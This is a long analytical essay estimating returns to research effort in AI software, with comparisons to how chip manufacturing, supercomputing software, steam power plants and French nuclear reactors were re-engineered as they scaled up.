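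Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data and found only weak evidence that this measure of effort affects productivity (p = 0.13). Both series rise so smoothly that they are almost perfectly correlated, so 67 years of data contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues accept that anyone who assumes λ = 1, or at least a λ well above zero, can trust both the estimate of r and the finding that ideas get harder to find. The data do not establish that assumption, though it seems reasonable because research presumably contributes something to productivity.

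The 0.32 figure is not comparable with the figures for software, because r depends on how A is measured. Measuring the square of productivity instead of productivity itself would double r for the same history. The threshold of r = 1 also applies only to the feedback loop in which AI systems do the research. In a whole economy, growth can accelerate at a lower r, because extra output pays for more capital as well as more research.

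### Five estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for four other kinds of software. They measured effort by counting the people who wrote papers on each subject, using OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work. The table also includes Stockfish for comparison. The doubling times for effort are calculated from the growth rates or their ratios, and the ranges in the last column cover the middle 90 percent of the estimates.

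| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Measure of effort | Effort doubled every | r from dividing growth rates | r from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | Authors of papers on both computer vision and deep learning | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | Authors of papers on reinforcement learning | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
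| Satisfiability solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | Authors of papers on the satisfiability problem | 8 years | 4.17 | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | Authors of papers on linear programming | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | 15 months | Tests per day | 3 years | 2.4 | 0.8 (standard error 0.15) |

Satisfiability solvers look for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints. The reinforcement-learning figure concerns how much experience data, rather than compute, a program needs to reach a given score.

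Satisfiability solvers have the highest r, although they improved fairly slowly. Computer vision advanced nearly three times as fast, but its number of authors grew more than seven times as fast, so its r is less than half as large. A field that suddenly becomes popular tends to have a low r even when it is making good progress.

The figure of 3.5 is also the least trustworthy, because it depends on a two-year doubling time that nobody measured directly. Erdil and colleagues inferred that doubling time from the usual two-year doubling of hardware efficiency and another paper's statement that better algorithms had helped solvers at least as much as better hardware had.

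For these four fields, the researchers had only one figure for progress over the whole period, far too little to fit three parameters. They therefore started with a wide range of plausible values, with 90 percent of the probability between 0.03 and 37, and used the one figure to narrow it. The figure does narrow the range, but the result depends on assumptions about typical growth, and a single figure cannot test whether the model suits the field. The resulting 90 percent range lies entirely above 1 only for satisfiability solvers.

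The estimates of λ are even less precise. For computer vision they range from 0.3 to 6. The uncertainty makes little difference while effort grows smoothly, because only r matters then. But if the number of researchers suddenly increased a hundredfold, progress would be 100 times as fast at λ = 1 and only 4 times as fast at λ = 0.3.

### From computer vision to a range of 1 to 4

From these results, Eth and Davidson estimate that r for AI software in general is roughly 1 to 4, "with high uncertainty". Of the five results, they give the most weight to computer vision, at 1.4, because it relies on deep learning and its figure concerns training compute. The solvers and Stockfish resemble current AI less, because solvers do not usually use deep learning and the Stockfish progress that interests economists comes mostly from conventional programming. They mention a preliminary, unpublished analysis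 by Epoch AI that put r for language models at least as high as for computer vision.

A broad study of algorithms found that, for problems with very large datasets, the median class of algorithm improved by 28 percent a year. US employment in programming and the number of computer-science degrees both grew by about 7 percent a year between 1970 and 2014, so the ratio gives an estimate of 4 for r. Eth and Davidson call this estimate questionable, with good reason. Most programmers do not design algorithms, and the classes improved at very different rates. Nearly half hardly improved, and the same calculation would put r close to 0 for them. About a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year, which would put r above 10.

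They then made two upward adjustments. The first would raise r by up to a factor of two to account for methods that multiply the gains from better training, such as fine-tuning, tools that let a model act on its own outputs, and techniques that make it run faster. They base this on an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements after the main training run were equivalent to a threefold increase in compute each year, about the same as the 2.8-fold gain from better training algorithms. Together, the two gains make the logarithm of efficiency grow about twice as fast as better training algorithms alone would, so r doubles if the count of researchers already covers both kinds of work. Anthropic gave no reasoning for its estimate.

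The second adjustment is for new capabilities. Studies of efficiency measure how much less compute a model needs to do what an older one did, so they miss much of the value of models that can do new things. Eth and Davidson count a new capability as a doubling of software if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies of the model. They suggest, without a calculation, that this could plausibly double r again. They also point out a risk of double counting, because a developer can use a gain in training efficiency to build a model that needs less compute or a more capable one, but cannot use all of it for both.

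Applying both doublings in full to 1.4 would give 5.6, so a range of 1 to 4 includes some caution. The range is still a judgement that depends largely on the adjustments. Without them, the evidence from computer vision is consistent with values above and below 1.

### Language models

Cunningham and colleagues published a newer estimate for frontier language models in September 2026. They treat research effort as a mixture of staff, experiment compute and the compute used to run AI systems that help with research. They calculate the growth of effort as the average growth of these inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. They use these weights because a laboratory that spends its money well gets the same progress from an extra dollar on any input, so the growth rate of an input that takes a third of the budget should get a third of the weight.

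Staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. If both are rounded to threefold, combined research input also grows threefold a year, however spending is divided between staff and chips, which is unknown. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study put software progress at threefold a year as well, which gives r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1.

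The result equals the threshold exactly only because the inputs are round numbers. Cunningham and colleagues also leave out the fastest-growing input, the compute used to run coding models, because it is probably still a small share of spending. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used this way had grown 100-fold in six months. If this use made up 5 percent of spending and grew at that pace, total effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year rather than threefold, and r would be 0.73 unless software progress had also sped up.

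The figure for software progress matters even more. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, who led the study behind the threefold rate, now estimates progress at about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The higher figure includes improvements made after the main training run, which his earlier study left out. Newer studies he lists have central estimates between 3- and 20-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a test of general knowledge, which suggests progress of two- to fivefold a year.

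A single model can greatly change the results of some of the methods behind these figures. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would make software about 240 million times as efficient after a year. Ho dismisses such results, and describes his own tenfold figure as a guess that could change from day to day.

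The table shows what r would be at different rates of progress. It includes the rates that Cunningham and colleagues attribute to Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, where progress depends on scale.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Basis | r if effort triples each year | r if effort doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 0.8 | 1.3 |
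| 3-fold | Ho's 2024 study | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | Ho's estimate in 2026 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 50-fold | Top of Ho's 80 percent interval | 3.6 | 5.6 |

Ho writes that a yearly gain of tenfold rather than threefold should raise r "several-fold". By the formula, r roughly doubles, because it depends on the logarithm of the gain. Even a doubling would change some conclusions. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain itself on fixed inputs if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9 percent. With r = 2.1 and everything else unchanged, the requirement would fall to about 7 percent, below their estimate.

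Ho also suspects progress may have sped up recently. If so, combining the latest rate of progress with older staff figures would overstate r, and the division would also be unreliable because it assumes steady growth.

### Who counts as a researcher

Every estimate also depends on whose work the analyst counts. A narrow group usually grows faster than a broad one because it starts very small. Few people were publishing on deep learning and computer vision in 2012, so their number doubled every 13 months. If the people who drove progress came from a wider community that doubled every two years, the same efficiency gains would imply r = 2.7 instead of 1.45.

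Changes in the average researcher's ability could raise or lower the estimate of r. If average ability fell by 20 percent each time the number of authors doubled, effective effort would grow only 1.6-fold per doubling, and r for computer vision would rise from 1.45 to about 2.1. Frontier laboratories may instead have attracted abler people as salaries rose, in which case effective effort grew faster than headcount and r is lower than estimated. Cunningham and colleagues' figures cover all employees, so hiring more sales staff would look like growth in research effort.

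Author counts leave out the compute used for experiments. This omission is serious for language models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. If staff, compute and efficiency all triple, an analyst who looks only at staff will conclude that doubling the staff would double efficiency.

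The measured returns may depend on adding chips as well as researchers. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour is given a one-third weight in research effort, doubling the staff without adding chips would raise total effort by only 26 percent. At r = 1, efficiency would also rise by 26 percent, so r for labour alone would be about 0.33. That figure may be too low, because better software also makes experiments cheaper, but much of the measured return could still be due to compute.

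Another mismatch is that most of the studies measure the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips could support depends on the compute needed to run one. If a better method matches an old model's performance using half the parameters and half the training text, training takes a quarter of the compute but running takes half, so r would be twice as high measured on training as on running. The difference was small in image recognition, at least, where Eth and Davidson report that OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15 months.

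### Adaptation work in the estimates

None of these estimates separates adaptation work from the search for better methods, so the estimated r is the average return on both.

Counts of researchers include different amounts of adaptation work depending on their source. Engineers who keep a training cluster running seldom publish papers about it, so counts of authors probably miss many of them, while staff numbers at OpenAI or Anthropic include them all. This may partly explain why the estimates differ between computer vision (1.4) and language models (1).

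A rising share of adaptation work would make measured r too low, but the share would have to rise very steeply to affect r as much as the uncertainty about software progress does. If a laboratory tripled its staff of 100 every year for three years, to 2,700, while the share doing adaptation rose from 30 to 60 percent, the number working on better methods would grow from 70 to 1,080, or about 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency also tripled each year, r would be 1.2 instead of the 1 calculated from total staff. For r to be 2, the adaptation share would have to reach about 87 percent.

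Adaptation sometimes produces measured gains, as Moonshot's changes to Muon did, although the example assumes it produces none. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish staff numbers by seniority and by whether staff are researchers or engineers. These figures would show whether the share of engineers has been rising, but they wouldn't cleanly separate adaptation from improving methods, because many engineers improve methods and many researchers adapt old ones to larger models.

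## How chips and supercomputing were re-engineered at each step

For decades, chip manufacturers and supercomputer programmers have used methods that stop being good enough at the next step. A factory set up for one generation of transistors needs new equipment and procedures to make the next, and a program that suits one supercomputer may run badly on its successor. Both fields progressed anyway, and economists have estimated how much research this took for chips each year since 1971.

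### What a new generation of chips requires

A chip is a piece of silicon with transistors (tiny electrical switches) joined by layers of wiring. For several decades, each new generation shrank a transistor's length and width to about 0.7 times their previous size, halving its area and doubling the number that fit on a chip.

Manufacturers print the circuit by lithography, projecting light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. The narrowest line they can print is roughly

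k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the process and is hard to push below about 0.3. With light of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, the limit is about 43 nanometres. For some years engineers got below it by printing a single layer in several passes. They then moved to light of 13.5 nanometres, for which the limit is about 12 nanometres at an NA of 0.33. Air and glass absorb this light, so the new machines needed a vacuum, mirrors instead of lenses, and new light sources, masks and coatings.

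Some materials also stop working as transistors shrink. By the mid-2000s, the insulating layer under a transistor's control electrode was about five atoms thick, and current leaked through it. In 2007 Intel replaced the usual silicon dioxide with a hafnium compound, which can be thicker for the same electrical effect. It also had to change the electrode's material.

Each process also has its own design rules, which set the minimum widths, spacings and permitted shapes. When a circuit moves to a new process, designers have to lay it out again even if its logic has not changed.

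Then the factory has to raise its yield, the share of chips that work. If fatal defects fall at random, yield is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A one-square-centimetre chip has a yield of 90 percent at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, but only 37 percent at 1 defect per square centimetre. New processes usually start with many defects, and smaller features mean that smaller specks of dust can ruin a chip. Engineers therefore have to track down the causes of defects again.

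Much still carries over from one chip generation to the next. Engineers reuse circuit logic and design each new generation on computers built from the last, and factories keep using older lithography machines for the coarser layers.

### Why smaller transistors stopped being faster

Until the mid-2000s, shrinking transistors made them faster without making chips run hotter. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described what happens if the voltage falls along with the transistor's size. The table shows the effect of shrinking transistors by one generation, with and without lowering the voltage.

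| Multiplied by | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, clock speeds up | Voltage fixed, clock unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

The supply voltage could not keep falling, because a transistor leaks a little current even when off. To run at a lower supply voltage, a transistor needs a lower threshold voltage, the voltage at which it switches on, and leakage rises roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt the threshold drops. Once leakage made up a large part of a chip's power use, manufacturers had little room to lower the voltage further.

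Clock speeds stalled at a few gigahertz, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip. Old programs had previously run faster on new chips without any changes, but now programmers usually had to divide a program's work among the cores to get the same benefit. Part of the work of adapting to new chips therefore moved from the chip industry to the people who write demanding software.

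### Eighteen times the researchers, with high returns

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. To estimate the number of researchers, they added up the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers worldwide and divided the total by a skilled worker's wage, as they did for the whole economy.

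The share of each budget that went to chips was hard to determine, so it was estimated from patents. Semiconductors made up 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 but 8 percent in 2010, so weighting Intel's budget by that share gives a much smaller increase than counting the whole budget. The last column of the table below shows the growth rate of chip density divided by the growth rate of effort, which is the shortcut for r from the previous section.

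| Research counted | Increase in effort, 1971–2014 | r |
|---|---|---|
| Every company's budget, weighted by its share of chip patents | 8-fold | 7.2 |
| The same, with conglomerates and some newer companies at half weight | 11-fold | 6.2 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 5.2 |
| All research by chip companies, with conglomerates and some newer companies at half weight | 26-fold | 4.6 |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 2.5 |

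The last row is misleading, because Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971 and grew much faster than the rest. Alexey Guzey and colleagues were right that the result for chips depends on how one counts, but r is well above 1 in every row.

An 18-fold rise in effort is consistent with an r of 5 because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, a roughly 3-million-fold increase. Effort therefore rose only about 14 percent per doubling. An r of 5 is higher than the central estimates for any of the software fields in the previous section. With r = 1, effort would have had to rise 3-million-fold as well.

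Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, fell about 7 percent a year for chips, compared with 5 percent for the US economy. With steady growth, this yearly fall equals the rate of progress divided by r, which is 35/5 for chips and about 1.5/0.3 for the economy. Chip research got harder quickly because the industry was advancing quickly, and Bloom's group suggests that demand for better chips made the extra researchers worth paying for.

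Tom Davidson measured progress by computing power per dollar instead of density and got similar results. Eth and Davidson cite his earlier estimates that r was about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics processors (GPUs) between 2006 and 2022. They warn that both may be somewhat too high, because they credit research with savings that came from factory workers gaining experience and production growing. Much of the additional research money also paid for more expensive experiments, so we can't infer from these estimates what more researchers could have achieved without that extra spending on experiments.

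The GPU figure covers the years after clock speeds stalled. Returns to chip research apparently stayed high, but only people whose programs could run on GPUs got the full benefit.

### Why scientific programs had to be rewritten

Supercomputers had many processors long before desktop machines did. A typical simulation divides space into a grid, gives each processor a block of it, and exchanges values between neighbouring blocks after every time step. Suppose the grid has 1,000 points in each direction. With 1,000 processors, each block contains a million points and sends about 60,000 values to its neighbours. With a million processors, each block contains 1,000 points and sends about 600 values. The calculation per processor has shrunk a thousandfold but the communication only a hundredfold, so communication that used to take little of a program's running time may now take most of it.

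Work that cannot be divided among processors causes a similar problem. If it takes 1 percent of a program's running time on one processor, 100 processors make the program 50 times as fast, but 10,000 make it only 99 times as fast.

Many scientists therefore use only a small part of a large machine. *Balancing act*, a blog post from EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, reports that on ARCHER, a British machine with 118,020 cores, far more jobs used 5,000 to 10,000 cores than used any larger number. A scientist with a fixed allowance of computing time often gets more results from several efficient runs than from a single enormous run. The post's author had seen more demand for additional computing than for larger simulations, and thought that many smaller simulations brought more benefit overall.

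GPUs required bigger changes. A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work best when they all do the same operation on different data. Programmers had to reorganise loops so that enough identical work was ready at once, and move less data between the GPU's memory and the main processor's. They also had to merge small tasks, because if a task takes 10 microseconds to start and 2 to run, the GPU is idle most of the time.

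Early results were modest for the work involved. *Porting Large HPC Applications to GPU Clusters* (2013) reports that VERTEX, a program for simulating exploding stars, ran twice as fast on clusters with hundreds of GPU nodes. The researchers thought they could reach a threefold gain by also moving an equation solver to the GPUs, but they worried about who would maintain the new code. *Modern Gyrokinetic Particle-In-Cell Simulation of Fusion Plasmas on Top Supercomputers* (2015) describes a fusion program that gained up to 4.7 times in speed from GPUs, but programmers had to rewrite whole sections in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for GPUs.

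Even a successful port to new hardware can create a new bottleneck. *Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems for faster-than-real-time precipitate aging predictions* (2026) describes a program that simulates changes inside metal alloys. In one test on Summit, an American supercomputer with Nvidia GPUs, miscellaneous operations ran only 1.8 times as fast on GPUs, while the main calculations sped up far more. As a result, the miscellaneous operations' share of the running time rose from 6 percent to 35 percent. These percentages imply that the whole program ran about 10 times as fast, and that it would have run only about 30 times as fast even if the main calculations had taken no time. On Frontier, a newer machine, the miscellaneous operations sped up about as much as everything else.

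### The Exascale Computing Project

The largest organised effort of this kind was the US Department of Energy's Exascale Computing Project, which prepared software for machines capable of 10^18 calculations a second. The project began in 2016, lasted seven years and cost $1.8 billion, according to its *Foundations to National Progress*. Diachin (2023) told the department's advisers in *DOE Exascale Computing Project Update for the September ASCAC Meeting* that the project had about 1,000 participants at 15 national laboratories and dozens of universities and companies. The budget included more than $280 million for research by six hardware companies.

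The project supported 25 scientific applications, including simulations of wind farms, earthquakes and nuclear reactors. Eleven had a target of producing scientific results 50 times as fast as at the start. Lori Diachin, the project's director, reported in the final update that nine had passed it (Diachin, 2024, in *DOE Exascale Computing Project*). Their gains were 70, 74, 271, 301, 334, 398, 493, 500 and 3,467 times. By the final count, ten of the eleven had met their targets, according to the former director, Kothe (2025), in *Exascale Computing Project*. The other 14 only had to show that they could run a specified problem that needed an exascale machine, and 12 did.

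Planners had chosen 50 as roughly the gain that the new hardware would give a program that used it efficiently. Dividing each application's gain by 50 therefore gives an estimate of how much came from software, which is a factor of 1.4 for the application with the smallest gain, 6.7 for the median and 69 for the largest. By this estimate, about a third of the median application's doublings came from better software and two-thirds from hardware.

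Almost all of Frontier's computing power is in its GPUs, so a program that could not use them would have received very little of the 50-fold gain. On that view, nearly the whole gain depended on adapting the programs. Nobody can cleanly separate the contributions of the new machine and the rewritten program, because each was of little use without the other. Each team also measured progress against its own earlier program, so a slower starting point made the gain look larger.

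Some of the software work was research rather than translation of existing code. Simulations of power grids, for example, must solve long sequences of equations with no regular pattern, which GPUs handle poorly. The project's teams developed new solvers that found groups of unknowns the GPU could calculate at the same time. These solvers outperformed every existing CPU solver the teams tested.

The results are probably better than the average scientific program would achieve. The department chose the 25 applications from 150 proposals. *Experiences Readying Applications for Exascale* (2023) adds that the teams generally had experience with GPUs, early access to hardware and dedicated expert help.

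### What carried over to the next machine

Supercomputer programs, like chips, had to be adapted repeatedly. Programmers divided the work among more processors, then rewrote their code for GPUs, and then had to support GPUs from several companies, because Frontier uses AMD's and Aurora, the second American exascale machine, uses Intel's. GENE, a fusion program that researchers had moved to GPU clusters in the same 2013 project as VERTEX, needed further changes a decade later to run on Aurora.

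The later ports had more existing software to build on. Many of the exascale teams first wrote code for one company's GPUs, or marked existing loops to run on a GPU, and then switched to shared tools. Kokkos, for example, lets a programmer write a loop once and compile it for different companies' chips. Other teams relied on shared libraries for the most demanding calculations. *Scalable Delivery of Scalable Libraries and Tools* (2023) counts 70 libraries and tools, and nearly 300 documented cases of teams integrating them with other software.

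Aurora was a fair test of whether this work carried over. By May 2024, 13 application teams had their programs fully running on it and two more had theirs partly running, though the teams had been able to prepare on a smaller machine with the same chips. Most teams never measured their gains on Aurora, because the project ended at about the time the machine opened to them. *Aurora* (2025) reports strong performance from the few that did. The alloy program, which uses Kokkos, gained a factor of 4.7 to 17.5 from either Nvidia or AMD GPUs.

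| Question | Chips | Supercomputing |
|---|---|---|
| Did the adaptation recur? | Yes, with every process generation | Yes, with more processors and with each new kind of GPU |
| Did it accumulate? | Mostly. Logic, older equipment and know-how carry over, but layouts and much of the process do not | Increasingly, through shared tools and libraries |
| Did effort per step rise? | Yes, about 18-fold from 1971 to 2014 | Unknown |
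| What limited it? | Heat and leakage, the wavelength of light, defects and the cost of research | Communication, work that cannot be divided, access to new machines and steady funding |

It is unknown whether adapting supercomputers to new scales has come to require more effort, because the exascale project has no earlier counterpart with comparable records. The project cost an average of about $260 million a year, which shows that adaptation was expensive, but not that it had become more expensive.

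Some of the limits were organisational. Kothe guesses that unnecessary management rules added about 10 percent to the project's cost and time, and says that developers of debugging tools had trouble getting hardware specifications early enough. The project ended without a formal successor, which puts its software at risk because somebody has to update the shared libraries for every new chip.

### How far the comparison with machine learning holds

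In machine learning, as in chips and supercomputing, fixing one problem can expose another. Moonshot fixed the growth of weights under the Muon optimizer, then found that attention scores grew too large in a larger model. Earlier work also makes later work easier. OpenAI estimates that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4, much as a supercomputing team can build on Kokkos and tested libraries it inherits.

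The r of 5 for chips does not apply to machine learning software, because the goal of chip research is to make transistors smaller. An engineer who adapts lithography to the next size also raises density, so all of that effort counts towards measured progress. Measures of software progress in machine learning exclude growth in training compute, so engineers who only make a larger run possible add to research effort but not to measured progress. If analysts also counted compute, a threefold yearly gain in software and a fivefold gain in compute would make a 15-fold gain, and with effort tripling each year, r would be about 2.5 instead of 1. But much of the growth in compute comes from spending on chips, so the higher figure would not measure returns to research either.

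Machine learning has also scaled up much faster than supercomputing. Frontier, the fastest American supercomputer in 2022, was about 70 times as fast as Titan, the fastest in 2012, and programmers knew years ahead roughly what hardware to expect. The compute used to train leading AI models grows fivefold a year, so it increases 70-fold in a little over two and a half years. Shared tools therefore have less time to mature before the next change of scale.

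A scientist who rewrites a simulation can run the old and new versions on the same small problem and check that the answers agree. The equations stay the same, so most of the uncertainty is about speed. A developer who trains a larger model also has to find out whether the method still works, which small tests may not show, and supercomputing offers little guidance on that.

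## How power stations and chemical plants were scaled up

Builders of supercomputers and AI clusters scale up mainly by connecting more processors, while power and chemical engineers have more often enlarged the machine itself, because one big boiler, reactor or tank usually costs less than several small ones. It is easier to calculate why a design fails at a larger size for power stations and chemical plants than for machine learning systems, and the plant records cover several decades, including years when growth stopped.

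### Sahal's theory: growth forces redesign

Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, argued around 1980 that making a machine larger strains its design until engineers have to change it. Cantley and Sahal (1980), in *Who Learns What*, start from geometry. Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its surface area by four but its volume and weight by eight. Parts that lose heat through their surface may then overheat, and parts that carry weight may bend. Eventually the designer has to alter the shape, add parts or change the materials.

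Power lines, for example, ran into new problems at higher voltages. On lines below 345 kilovolts, lightning determined how much insulation engineers needed. At 500 kilovolts, surges from switching the line on and off mattered more. At 765 kilovolts the lines became noisy, and at 1,100 they induced electric charge in nearby objects. Engineers kept finding remedies, such as a fairly cheap resistor and switch that dealt with the surges.

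Growth in size therefore drives innovation, because each limit gives engineers a specific problem to solve. But the solutions tend to add parts and work materials closer to their limits, which makes machines less reliable. By the 1940s, American tractor makers had modified the same basic design so often that its complexity had almost halted progress. Progress resumed when the three-point hitch, a new way of attaching ploughs and other tools, let them simplify the whole machine. Sahal discussed the role of basic designs again in *Technological guideposts and innovation avenues* (1985).

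Larger units also give engineers less practice. A country that needs 6,000 megawatts of new capacity can order sixty units of 100 megawatts or six of 1,000. British steelmakers ordered only four sinter plants (which prepare ore for blast furnaces) in a decade, and three contractors shared the orders.

The theory explains past redesigns better than it predicts future ones. Cantley and Sahal quote an engineer who could not say what would go wrong above 1,500 kilovolts, or whether higher voltages would still be worth the cost.

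### Steam power

A steam power unit burns fuel to boil water, and the steam turns a turbine that drives a generator. Its thermal efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that it converts into electricity. According to the historian Richard Hirsh's *Technology and Transformation in the American Electric Utility Industry* (1989), average efficiency in the United States rose from 3 percent in 1880 to 22 percent in 1947 and about 33 percent in the late 1950s, and then stopped rising.

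*Forward into the Past* (Gordon, 1992) combines Hirsh's history with records of nearly all American fossil-fuelled steam plants from 1948 to 1987. The table gives three- to five-year averages for new plants, with efficiency calculated from their fuel use.

| Period | Average capacity of a new plant (megawatts) | Thermal efficiency | Electricity per employee (million kilowatt-hours a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
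| Around 1950 | 85 | 28% | 8 |
| Around 1960 | 325 | 34% | 30 |
| Around 1970 | 578 | 34% | 34 |
| Around 1980 | 818 | 32% | 19 |

Many plants contain more than one unit, but the units themselves also grew. In 1948, 58 percent of new units were smaller than 50 megawatts, while in 1987, 60 percent were larger than 500 megawatts.

Better steels allowed power stations to use hotter steam at higher pressure, which raised efficiency. Some of these alloys came from wartime work on aircraft and artillery. Before the war, manufacturers usually ran each new size of equipment for a while and corrected its faults before designing the next. After the war, demand for electricity grew so fast that they began designing the next size before they had any experience with the last. At first this seemed to work. Westinghouse Engineer (1966), a manufacturer's magazine, estimated that larger sizes had cut the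 cost to utilities of buying and running equipment by 25 to 35 percent in 15 years.

The largest generating units developed faults, partly because enlarging a turbine blade increases the stress on it. A turbine's speed has to match the frequency of the grid, so designers can't simply run a bigger one more slowly. If a blade doubles in every dimension and turns at the same speed, it has eight times the mass at twice the distance from the shaft, so the pull on its root is 16 times as large. The root has only four times the cross-section, so the stress on the metal is four times as high. In large units, a blade weighing 7 pounds had to withstand up to 33 tons of force, and some blades twisted or cracked. Steam temperatures also rose by 100 degrees between the typical units of the 1950s and those of the 1960s, which made corrosion about fifty times as active.

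Between 1964 and 1973, units of 90 to 129 megawatts were available 88 percent of the time, but units of 600 megawatts or more were available only 73 percent of the time, according to industry figures in Cantley and Sahal. The large units were therefore out of service 2.3 times as much. Gordon's history gives a figure of up to five times, which may be true of the worst cases. Larger units also took longer to build. A line fitted to American data gives 33 months for a 200-megawatt unit and 54 months for a 600-megawatt unit.

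Utilities also largely abandoned one of the main advances, the supercritical boiler, which runs at such high pressure that water turns to steam without boiling. Supercritical boilers fell from 63 percent of new installations in 1970–74 to 6 percent in 1981–82. Gordon attributes the decline mainly to unexpected maintenance problems, which plant managers described to him in telephone interviews.

### Why growth in steam power stalled

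Hirsh blames technical limits made worse by management. Decades of success with one technology had led managers to expect that success to continue, and most of them did not recognise the problem or did not want to believe it. They concentrated on finance and public relations instead.

The main competing explanation is that the market nearly stopped growing. Energy prices rose in the 1970s, and the utility sector's output growth fell from about 6 percent a year in 1968–73 to 1 percent in 1973–78. With little new demand, a utility has less use for a huge unit. Gordon favors the technical explanation, partly because new plants around 1950 averaged two units each. He argues that utilities would have bought a single larger unit if one had been available at a lower cost per megawatt. But they might have preferred two units so that one breakdown would remove only half the capacity.

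Timing is a better test of the market explanation. Efficiency levelled off in the late 1950s, when demand was still growing quickly, so a weak market can't have been the cause. It also can't explain why utilities that were still buying new plants went back to lower-pressure boilers. The market explanation is more plausible for size, because units didn't stop growing until the mid-1970s, at about the same time as demand.

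Pollution rules added costs and maintenance staff in the 1970s, which explains some of the fall in output per employee. But the serious faults appeared in equipment from the early 1960s, before the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970. *Unleashing Innovation in Electricity Generation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that barriers to competition held back the industry's efficiency. Competition might well have helped, but utilities were also local monopolies during the decades of rapid progress.

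The stall in efficiency and the faults in large units are different problems. Conventional steam plants have a theoretical limit of about 48 percent efficiency, and a few of the best had reached 40 percent. Further gains needed exotic and expensive steels, so this looks like fishing out, in which the easy improvements are gone. The faults came from a failure of adaptation, and engineers corrected many of them once they had time. Westinghouse equipment shipped in 1965–69 broke down 9 percent of the time after its first year, compared with 0.5 percent for equipment shipped in 1980–84. Manufacturers had learned from the failures of the 1960s, and because units had stopped growing, what they learned still applied to the next order.

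### French nuclear reactors

France seemed well placed to avoid such problems because a single state utility, EDF, built 58 reactors between 1971 and 2002 in a few standard series, starting from a tested American design. EDF moved from 900 to 1,300 megawatts because it expected larger reactors to cost less per kilowatt.

Arnulf Grubler concluded in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010) that costs had risen instead. For the longer report behind the article, *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (2009), he knew EDF's total construction spending for each year but not the cost of each reactor, so he divided the annual totals among the reactors being built, using a typical pattern of spending over a project's life. After adjustment for inflation, the cost per kilowatt rose about 3.5-fold, from about 4,200 francs in 1974 to 14,500 for the last reactors.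 Under other assumptions, the increase ranged from 3-fold to 4.2-fold. In *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (2012), he put the increase at close to threefold, excluding one very expensive reactor.

In 2012 France's national audit office published the actual construction costs. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) used them to show that costs rose only about 1.5-fold between the first and last reactors. The table compares the two sets of figures, and its last column averages the audit office's costs for each series.

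| Series | Megawatts per reactor | Reactors | Average months to build | Grubler's estimate (1998 francs per kilowatt) | Audit figures (2010 euros per kilowatt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 | 6 | 63 | 4,900 | 870 |
| CP1 | 900 | 18 | 65 | 5,500 | 1,070 |
| CP2 | 900 | 10 | 67 | 6,500 | 1,120 |
| P4 | 1,300 | 8 | 78 | 6,900 | 1,280 |
| P'4 | 1,300 | 12 | 90 | 8,400 | 1,220 |
| N4 | 1,450 | 4 | 126 | 11,000–13,300 | 1,440 |

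The audit figures are the better evidence, since they record actual costs. The two sources differ most on the last reactors, from a period when EDF was building very few and Grubler's method was least reliable. His totals also included interest paid during construction, which the audit figures leave out. Slow projects accrue more interest, so this probably explains some of the gap.

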